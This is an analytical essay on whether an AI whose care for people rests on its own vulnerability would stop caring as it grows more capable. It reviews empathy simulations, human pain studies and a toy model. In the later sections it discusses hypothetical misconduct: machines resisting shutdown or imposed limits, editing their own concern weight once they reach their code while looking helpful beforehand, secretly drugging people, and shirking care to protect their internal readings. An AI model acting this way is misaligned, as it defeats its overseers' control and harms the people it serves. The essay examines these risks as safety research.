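In the simplest world, an agent called the Possessor has food, and at each step either eats or passes food to the Partner, which can do nothing for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 percent chance of turning low at each step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps. In the grid world, which uses the numbers above, the Possessor has to fetch food from one end of a row of five cells and carry it to the Partner at the other. The third is an open field where both agents can move, fetch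 food and share it. An agent whose energy drops below −0.7 can't move until the other feeds it, and an accident can leave either agent in this state at any time.

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of agent. One responded only to its own drive. Another could also observe its partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. For a third, which had what they call affective empathy, they added half the partner's drive to the agent's own:

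D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The remaining kind of agent had both the observation and the added drive.

The difference is easiest to see in a single choice. Suppose the Possessor in the grid has reached the Partner with a piece of food. Its own energy is −0.10, and the Partner's is −0.40. The formulas give these immediate rewards:

| Action | Own drive only | Half the Partner's drive added |
|---|---|---|
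| Eat the food | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Pass it to the Partner | −0.06 | 3.35 |

In all three worlds, Possessors with only their own drive (the "own drive only" column) didn't learn to help, even when they could see that the Partner was starving. Possessors with the added drive learned to help.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) gives the fullest figures. In this version, agents could no longer read each other's energy directly. Instead, each displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy, and the Possessor learned to decode the Partner's expression by practising on its own expression. Yoshida and Man trained each kind of agent 20 times in the grid and measured how long both agents stayed alive. Pairs in which the Possessor only observed the Partner lasted about 350 steps on average. An agent that starts at the set point and never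 eats lasts 333 steps, so these Partners ate almost nothing. With the Partner's drive added, the average was 2,147 steps (give or take 558). With both observation and added drive, it was 2,625 or 2,812, depending on the form in which the Possessor received the observation.

Possessors that shared the drive but could not observe the Partner seem to have fed it regardless of its energy level. In the simplest world, those that could also observe it passed food more often when its energy was low. Possessors that could only observe the Partner could detect its need but did not respond to it. The simulation therefore separated noticing from caring much more cleanly than experiments on people do.

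Accurate reading of expressions wasn't essential. When Yoshida and Man left the decoder untrained, so its estimates from expressions were more or less random, pairs with the added drive still survived an average of 1,125 to 1,628 steps, though results varied widely between runs. They could not fully explain this. A random decoder's output still changes when the Partner eats, and that change may sometimes have been enough to reward feeding the Partner.

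These results often count more against the original proposal than for it. The agents that did not help also had needs. In the field, both agents faced the same accidents, and an injured agent starved in about 300 steps unless the other fed it. This is close to the shared exposure that Aristotle and Rousseau thought would lead people to pity, but it produced no help. Aristotle could reply that these agents had no beliefs about what might happen to them. Still, vulnerability was not enough to make agents like these help. The help came from the added term, which the programmers wrote in by hand.

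The agents were also less vulnerable than they seem. Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a feedback loop in which a failing body becomes harder to look after. Only the field fits this definition, because in the other two worlds a Possessor can fetch and eat food equally well however hungry it is.

The agents also had little reason to avoid the end of an episode, which came for both when the Partner died. The reward counts only changes in drive, and Yoshida and Man describe no penalty for the episode's ending. A well-fed Possessor has no drive left to reduce, so it loses nothing if its Partner starves and the simulation stops. A reward for staying alive might have produced some self-interested helping even without the added term.

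### Changing the strength of the link

The strongest follow-up so far is a smaller and simpler simulation. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) wrote the agents' rules by hand instead of training them, so that every choice could be calculated exactly. Sanyal then varied the weight given to the partner's distress. At a weight of 0 it has no effect on the helper's choices, and at a weight of 1 it counts as much as the helper's own distress.

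In a one-step version, the helper starts with 0.55 units of energy on a scale from 0 to 1, and its passive partner with 0.20. The helper eats its one piece of food if the weight is below about 0.91 and otherwise gives it to the partner. Eating leaves the helper with 0.79 and the partner with 0.19, while giving leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44. In a longer version, the helper must fetch food and carry it along a corridor, past a hazard, to its partner. With the link, it delivered the food on the ninth of 18 steps. The partner finished with 0.27 units instead of 0.02, and the helper with 0.605 instead of 0.745.

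When Sanyal cut the link, or fed a false reading of the partner's energy into it, the helping stopped in both versions. The partner's death did not end the helper's episode, which removes the possible selfish motive in the earlier simulations. All 64 reruns of each condition gave identical results, but the program has no randomness, so this confirms only that it works as written. Helpers with no link ignored a partner they could observe, which is unsurprising because, as Sanyal acknowledges, the design gave the observation no other way to affect their choices. Sanyal also acknowledges that observing might be enough to produce helping in a richer system.

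Sanyal also varied "load", which changes the energy used in living and moving and the energy that food provides. Under low load, the helper in the corridor fed its partner at every weight tested from 0.25 up. Under medium and high load, it never did, even at a weight of 1. Sanyal describes this as a limit on what was feasible. The helper may not have had the time or energy to complete a rescue, and because load changed several things at once, the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Taken at face value, the result would be the opposite of Rousseau's view that hardship makes people kind, and closer to Aristotle's remark that people in a panic have no room for pity.

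Another approach makes agents need each other's company. In *[Social] Allostasis* (2025), simulated animals regulate both their energy and their "socialness", and those low in socialness seek out others and touch them. This is the kind of dependence on others that interests Magee and Smith. However, touching meets the need of the animal that does it, and the animals can only eat or touch, so they can't give each other food.

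### What the simulations do not vary

None of these simulations varies only how easily the helper can be harmed. In the grid, the Possessor has power over the Partner because it controls their only food, but the two use energy at the same rate and die at the same limits. Sanyal's helper starts better off than its partner. The study varies the strength of the link and the load, but not how much safer the helper is than its partner. No helper has a larger battery than its partner, a body that can't break, or backup copies, and none grows stronger during its life. Christov-Moore and colleagues leave agents with different kinds of body to future work. The simulations therefore don't directly test whether a machine's concern would last as it became more capable.

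The weight on the partner's drive was also fixed within each run. Yoshida and Man kept it at 0.5 however hungry or comfortable the Possessor was, and Sanyal changed it only between runs. No agent could reduce the weight or block the signal. People can do something like this by leaving the room, changing the subject or avoiding a grieving colleague. An agent penalized for another's distress could reduce the penalty either by helping or by not looking, but in these simulations it could do so only by helping.

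The agents are also all of the same kind. Yoshida and Man's Possessor can decode its Partner's expression because both agents produce expressions through an identical mechanism, a similarity Yoshida and Man compare to that between animals of the same species. A robot that learned about need from its own battery would have much less to go on when judging what a widow needs if she says she is fine.

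Machines with needs also pose risks that the simulations were too simple to show. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) warns that a machine may learn to improve its internal readings at the expense of the people it serves. A care robot might avoid heavy lifting to spare its joints, or cut short a difficult conversation because its stress reading was high. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that a machine with a drive to persist might resist being switched off. They argue, without testing either claim, that powerful machines with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may be easier to correct because they share some of our priorities.

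### Language models

Today's language models have no regulated needs of this sort built in. A chatbot told that its servers are overheating may sound alarmed, but it has no temperature of its own that it must keep down to go on working. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) suggests that battery charge, sensor damage or an overloaded processor could serve as bodily needs in a machine, but only if they belong to the system that controls its behaviour, "rather than merely described in text". Even then, it calls such grounding "a condition for emotional ownership, not a solution to alignment".

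## Whether a machine's concern would fade as it becomes less vulnerable

Suppose engineers built a care robot that looked after people because it could come to harm itself. They would then try to improve it, and most improvements to a robot make it harder to harm. The worry about such a machine is a short argument:

1. The machine cares about people only as far as it is vulnerable itself.
2. As the machine becomes more capable, it becomes less vulnerable. It can keep backup copies of itself, replace broken parts, and control its own supply of power and money.
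3. So as the machine becomes more capable, it cares less about people.

Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form. The second premise has some support. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent with more influence over its future can become less vulnerable. TU Dresden (2025), introducing an interview with the robotics researcher Merel Jung, remarked that giving a machine vulnerability "seems the opposite of what engineering is trying to do". The first premise goes further than the proposals for vulnerable machines. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that vulnerability gives a machine a reason to care, which allows for other reasons. The conclusion is an inference from their work and from Aristotle's and Rousseau's claim that people who feel safe do not pity others.

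The "only" in the first premise is easy to doubt, because a machine might need vulnerability to start caring but not to keep caring. A woman who became a nurse after a long illness may still be a good nurse twenty years later. Aristotle allowed for this when he wrote that people pity misfortunes they remember. Whether a robot's concern would also last depends on its design. If it calculates its concern from its current battery reading, a bigger battery will reduce that concern, but if its concern is a habit left over from training, the battery may make no difference.

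The second premise isn't always true either. A program that designs new drugs better than any chemist may still depend on chip factories and electricians, and its owner may be able to switch it off in a minute. Conversely, a thermostat in a bunker is very safe but can do almost nothing.

Becoming less vulnerable could also weaken a machine's concern by making it less like people. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect a vulnerable agent to extend its sense of itself to "other similarly embodied agents". A robot that its owners can restore from a backup is not much like a person, who can't be restored after death, even if overheating can still destroy the robot's body.

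### What a machine would share with powerful people

Experiments on powerful people support the argument only if whatever makes those people inattentive would also affect a machine.

Fiske's theory is the easiest to apply to machines. She thinks people watch those they depend on, and a robot could learn to do the same. If it gets its electricity from people who like it, trial and error will teach it to be likeable, and if it later learns to charge itself, the habit will be less useful. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's rewards might produce human kindness, gives a reason to expect the habit to disappear. In *Social drives 1*, a 2025 post, he distinguishes innate drives, which produce reward, from desires, which people learn because reward followed something. A desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. By the same reasoning, a robot that kept learning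 would soon stop being helpful once helping no longer brought reward. If its makers had switched off its learning before selling it, it would keep helping.

Fiske also suggested that powerful people have too much to attend to. Growing capability should ease this problem for a machine. A manager whose staff grows from ten to a hundred can't follow more people at once than before, but a machine with more computing power can. This helps only if its owners don't use the extra power to give it more people to look after.

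Keltner and colleagues think powerful people pursue rewards more eagerly because so many are within reach. A homeostatic agent would pursue them less eagerly, because it gains nothing by eating once it has all the energy it needs. It might become less watchful as threats disappeared, but only if its watchfulness was a response to them.

Magee and Smith's theory is partly about feeling distant from others, and that part would not apply to a machine that never felt close to anyone. The theory is also about abstract thinking, which a machine could share for a reason unrelated to its vulnerability. A program that allocates hospital beds may receive each patient as a row of figures, whether it runs on one fragile laptop or in ten guarded data centres.

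On Guinote's theory, a machine's concern for people would depend more on its goal than on how safe it was. A warehouse system with Ruth's job and an output target would overlook Daniel's shaking hands no matter how easily it could be damaged itself. Of the causes proposed for people, the loss of dependence is therefore the most likely to affect a machine as it becomes more secure, and only if the machine was interested in people because it needed them.

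### The evolutionary reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in 2008 that being corrupted by power is peculiar to humans. *Why Does Power Corrupt?* suggests that evolution favoured people who exploited power once they had it, because a chief who took many wives and gave his children more of the meat left more descendants. But nobody would make a man chief for promising to do that, and people are not perfect liars. A better strategy was for a young rebel to believe sincerely that the old chiefs were corrupt and overthrow them for the good of the tribe, without knowing that he would come to enjoy power himself.

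In a sequel, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky applied the idea to machines. He wrote that for a "Friendly AI", one designed to have good aims, to be corrupted by power "would be like it starting to bleed red blood". He argued that power's tendency to corrupt depends on particular brain circuits, which evolved for a reason that never applied to software.

Yudkowsky had not tested the evolutionary explanation, and he acknowledged that there may have been few chiefs to inherit the tendency from. As he understood it, hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop any one man from rising far above the others. The size of power's effect on kindness is also unclear. In pooled experiments, temporary power made little difference on average to how kindly people behaved, although a few minutes of power in a laboratory may not be enough to change people's behavior.

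Carl Shulman objected that it matters who gets power in the first place, since the people who gain it in Silicon Valley differ from those who win elections or rise in Chinese politics. Yudkowsky replied that he had not heard that all of Silicon Valley's chief executives were benevolent. Shulman's point also applies to machines. If a ruthless trading program earns more than a considerate one, companies will give ruthless programs more to control, even if gaining power doesn't change any of the programs.

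The evolutionary reply also does little to weaken the argument about vulnerability, because fading concern is different from corruption. Corruption, as Yudkowsky describes it, requires extra machinery that makes power enjoyable. A machine whose designers had tied its concern to a measure of its own vulnerability would need nothing extra, since its concern would fall as that measure fell. The reply does weaken the analogy with corrupt rulers, and that analogy is one reason people might find the argument convincing. But it doesn't show that machines wouldn't seek power. Money, computers and allies are useful for almost any goal, so a machine might gather them without enjoying it.

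### Chatbots in powerful roles

Language models complicate the evolutionary reply because they learn from human writing, which is full of arrogant kings and callous bosses. A model could learn this link between power and callousness without having the circuits that produced it in people. Researchers could easily test this by telling one copy of a chatbot that it runs a company and another that it is a junior clerk, then comparing their replies when a colleague mentions that his father has died.

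Telling a model to play a chief executive and seeing how it replies would give weak evidence about machines that become less vulnerable. The instruction changes a few words in the prompt, but it makes the system no harder to damage or switch off. The model might reply coldly only because it has learned how novelists write chief executives, or warmly because its makers trained it to be kind in every role. The power recall task, in which students remember a time they had power, has a similar weakness, but students at least have needs and fears that such a memory might affect.

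Researchers would learn more by giving an AI agent real control over something, such as a budget that other agents need for their work. They could vary whether those agents can cut off resources it needs, and avoid words like "boss" that invite it to play a role. This would test dependence, which is only one part of vulnerability.

### When people feel less pain themselves

Some researchers have come closer to testing the first premise in people, by reducing their sensitivity to pain instead of giving them power.

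In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) gave about half of 102 people an inactive pill and told them it was a powerful painkiller. Everyone then received electric shocks and watched another person in the room receive them. The placebo group rated their own shocks as less painful (d = 0.79). They also rated the other person's shocks as less painful (d = 0.52, interval about 0.13 to 0.91), although they knew that person's pain had not changed, and found the shocks less unpleasant to watch (d = 0.44).

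In a second experiment, 50 people took the placebo, and half also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the effects of the body's own opioids. The naltrexone group gave higher ratings on all three questions, so the placebo may have dulled both people's own pain and their response to someone else's through these opioids. These experiments are close to what Rousseau had in mind, because a placebo works by making people believe they are protected from something that can still hurt others.

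The finding has not held up consistently. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered study of 90 people at the same university. The placebo again reduced participants' own pain, but its effects on their empathy were between 0.04 and 0.15, and none was significant. With 45 people in each group, an estimate of 0.15 has a confidence interval from about -0.26 to 0.56, so the study doesn't rule out the earlier effect. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021) had tested a placebo gel on one part of the body and found no loss of empathy specific to pain in that part.

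The 2022 study also measured helping. On each trial, the other person was supposedly due six shocks, and participants could prevent between one and five of them by squeezing a handle hard. The placebo group helped less often than the other group when squeezing would prevent only one shock, but about equally often when it would prevent five. If feeling protected reduces willingness to help, it may do so mainly when help would achieve little.

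In the most recent study, *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) gave 35 people naltrexone on one day and a placebo on another. They told participants that both pills would improve a brain scan, so that nobody would expect a change in pain. The researchers expected naltrexone to increase pain, but participants rated their own shocks as less painful (d = 0.43) and another person's as less unpleasant to watch (d = 0.36). Their estimates of how much the other person's shocks hurt did not change significantly, and neither did the time they could keep a hand in cold water. People's own pain and their discomfort at someone else's had again changed together.

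Braunstein and colleagues note that the placebo findings all come from their own laboratory and have not yet been independently replicated. In related work from other laboratories, a team in China reported in *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* that a placebo reduced activity in a sensory brain region during empathy for pain, and *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* describes a similar effect of hypnosis.

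Ordinary painkillers may work in the same way. In two double-blind experiments at Ohio State University, with 80 and 114 students, those who took 1,000 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol) showed less empathy for other people's pain than those who took a placebo. In the first experiment, the acetaminophen group rated their distress at stories about injuries at 2.15 out of 5 on average, and the placebo group rated theirs at 2.75. However, Mischkowski, Crocker and Way found in *A social analgesic?* (2019) that acetaminophen also reduces empathy for other people's good experiences. The drug may therefore dull feelings in general, in which case the results are weak evidence that caring about others' pain depends on feeling one's own.

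People born without the ability to feel pain are a more extreme case. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues found that these patients knew which injuries hurt as well as other people did, and recognised pain in faces about as readily. But when they watched painful accidents without seeing or hearing the victim react, they rated the pain lower than other people did and were less upset. The more empathic patients perceived more pain, both in faces and in accidents. A later brain-imaging study, summarised by the British Psychological Society, suggests that the patients rely on perspective-taking to make up for never having felt pain.

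Patients who cannot feel pain are more vulnerable than most people, since they can burn a hand without noticing. A robot without pain signals could also be harmed without feeling it, however fragile it was. It might overlook someone's injury if they didn't cry out, but the patients' empathy suggests that it could still learn to recognise and respond to pain in others. None of these studies made anyone harder to injure, so they test only the part of the argument's first premise that says concern depends on feeling pain.

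### A toy model

An example with invented numbers shows what the argument leaves out. A person has a need of size 1, and helping would meet it but place a burden of 0.2 on the machine. The machine gives the person's need a weight of 0.5 and helps whenever the weighted need is greater than the burden. Its vulnerability, v, runs from 1 (as fragile as a person) to 0 (nothing can hurt it).

If the machine's concern is proportional to its vulnerability, v, the weight becomes 0.5v. The machine helps only when 0.5v is greater than 0.2, so it stops helping once v falls to 0.4, as we would expect from the argument.

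But a machine may also lose less by helping as it becomes less vulnerable. Giving away an hour of battery charge is a serious loss for a robot with two hours left and a trivial one for a robot with its own power station. If the machine's concern is 0.5v and its loss from helping is 0.2v, where v is its vulnerability, the concern outweighs the loss whenever v is above zero.

If the machine's designers fix the weight at 0.5, the calculation no longer depends on v, and the machine always gains 0.5 and loses 0.2.

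Finally, suppose the machine has no concern for the person and helps only because it may be helped later. There is a 60 percent chance that the person will return the favour, which is worth v to the machine. The less the machine needs, the smaller v is. The machine helps when 0.6v is greater than 0.2, so it stops when v falls below about 0.33.

| Why the machine helps | Net gain at v = 1 | At v = 0.5 | At v = 0.3 | At v = 0.1 | Helping stops |
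|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern falls with v, cost stays the same | 0.30 | 0.05 | -0.05 | -0.15 | below 0.4 |
| Concern and cost both fall with v | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.03 | never |
| Concern has a fixed weight | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | never |
| Help in exchange for later help | 0.40 | 0.10 | -0.02 | -0.14 | below 0.33 |

Even if a less vulnerable machine cares less, it may not help less. That depends on whether its concern falls faster than what it loses by helping. If both fall together, the net gain from helping becomes so small that almost anything else could outweigh it. At v = 0.1, a competing task worth 0.05 to the machine would be enough to stop it from helping.

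Exchange is the least reliable basis for helping. If the burden of helping shrank along with the machine's vulnerability, v, helping would be worthwhile at every level of v, but only as long as people still had something to offer. If the chance of a useful favour in return also shrank, from 0.6 to 0.6v, the machine would weigh an expected benefit of 0.6v² against a burden of 0.2v, and would again stop helping once v fell below about 0.33.

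In the grid world built by Yoshida and Man, the Possessor gives a fixed weight to the Partner's energy, but its own next meal matters less to it as its own energy rises. When the hungry Partner's energy is -0.40, the Possessor gets more immediate reward from passing a piece of food to the Partner than from eating it, as long as the Possessor's own energy is above about -0.22. Below that, eating brings more reward. In this formula, making the helper more secure therefore makes it more generous.

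### Fixing the weight

The simplest way to stop concern from fading is therefore to give the machine a fixed weight on other people's needs, like the one Yoshida and Man gave their agents. But the machine responds to its estimate of people's distress, and that estimate can fall without anyone being better off.

Byrnes thinks something similar happens in people. He proposes that the brain has a "Sympathy Reward", which makes people feel good when a friend seems happy and bad when a friend seems to suffer. People can escape the bad feeling by helping, but they can also look away, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, start seeing them as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that nothing is wrong.

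Seeing others as unimportant is the most relevant of these to a machine that grows stronger. Byrnes suggests that people feel more sympathy for someone who seems important to them, and less for someone with whom they have little at stake. A machine with the same mechanism might lose concern for people because they had become less important to its plans, even if it was no less vulnerable. Byrnes describes the mechanism in people and doesn't draw this conclusion about machines. Designers who understood it could leave it out.

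Even if the weight a machine gave to people's welfare never changed, it could still help them in the wrong way. Byrnes points out that sympathy on its own would favour slipping antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, and that people can manipulate a sympathetic person by pretending to be upset. A machine that treated millions of people could secretly drug many of them, and any of them could try to manipulate it. The weight could also be so high that a care robot would never stop to recharge, like the minds Yudkowsky imagines in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which are so afraid of harming others that they refuse to breathe in case they use up someone's oxygen.

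A capable machine might also be able to change the weight itself. Suppose it counts 0.3 against deleting its concern for people, which it need do only once, and 0.2 against each act of helping. If it aims to keep its own distress reading low, deletion is the better option once there are two or more people to help. But if it aims to meet people's needs, it also counts 0.5 against deletion for each person it would then leave without help. That is more than the 0.2 it counts against helping them, so it has no reason to delete its concern. Machines with these two aims could behave identically until they gained access to their own code, so watching them help people beforehand would not show which aim each one had.

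Byrnes asks why people don't always look away when their friends suffer. He answers that anxiety draws their attention back and that they love their friends. He also thinks people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion, a motive he calls "Approval Reward". Designers could try to give a machine the same motive, but it would work only if the machine valued people's opinion, and a machine much more powerful than people might not. In a discussion of another post, *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes wrote that he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward would not work in artificial general intelligence, though he had no proof that it couldn't.

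### Keeping the machine breakable

Designers could instead keep the machine vulnerable, for example by not allowing backups or by giving it parts that only people can replace. In the toy model, this would mean never letting v fall below 0.4.

A machine rewarded for staying within safe limits would have a reason to resist, because it gains from every protection its designers forbid. The more capable it becomes, the better it will be at obtaining those protections. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) raises a related objection to robots that really feel. An agent driven to reduce its own pain would in effect have a survival instinct, and it might try to eliminate whatever caused the pain, including the people who wanted its empathy. The same work asks whether building such a robot would amount to inflicting pain on it, and whether that is necessary.

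Keeping a machine vulnerable might not make it care, either. In a comment on *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, Byrnes replied "Basically yes" to the question of whether sociopaths are the way they are because their approval reward is weak, and added that their sympathy reward is weak too. If he is right, sociopaths lack concern because of these weak rewards, even though they are vulnerable like other people.

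Keeping a machine dependent on people is easier to defend as a way of controlling it than as a way of sustaining its concern for them. If only people can replace its battery, they can refuse when it behaves badly. But it might behave well only as long as it needed their help.

### Concern modelled on parents

Other proposals avoid the problem by not basing a machine's concern on its own vulnerability, and usually take a parent as their model. In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, proposed giving advanced AI something like a mother's instincts towards people. A mother is far stronger than her baby, has nothing to fear from it, and gets no favours in return for feeding it. If concern depended on one's own vulnerability, healthy, wealthy parents would care less about their babies than poor, sick parents do, which few people would expect.

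Parents are vulnerable too, and losing a child may be the worst thing that can happen to them. But they are vulnerable to that loss because they love the child, as Nussbaum's account implies. In the toy model, a parent's concern has a fixed weight, probably a very high one.

It is harder to say how anyone would build parental love into a machine. Byrnes thinks that love and sympathy have separate circuits in the brain. If so, a designer who had reproduced sympathy would still have to reproduce love. Parental love is also selective. Parents who would die for their own child may feel little for the child next door, but a machine would have to care about billions of strangers the way parents care about their own child.

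Parents also decide things for their children. A mother is right to take scissors away from a toddler, but her son could reasonably object if she still did it when he was an adult. A machine that cared for adults as a parent cares for a small child might never neglect them, however powerful it became, but it might also never let them refuse its help.
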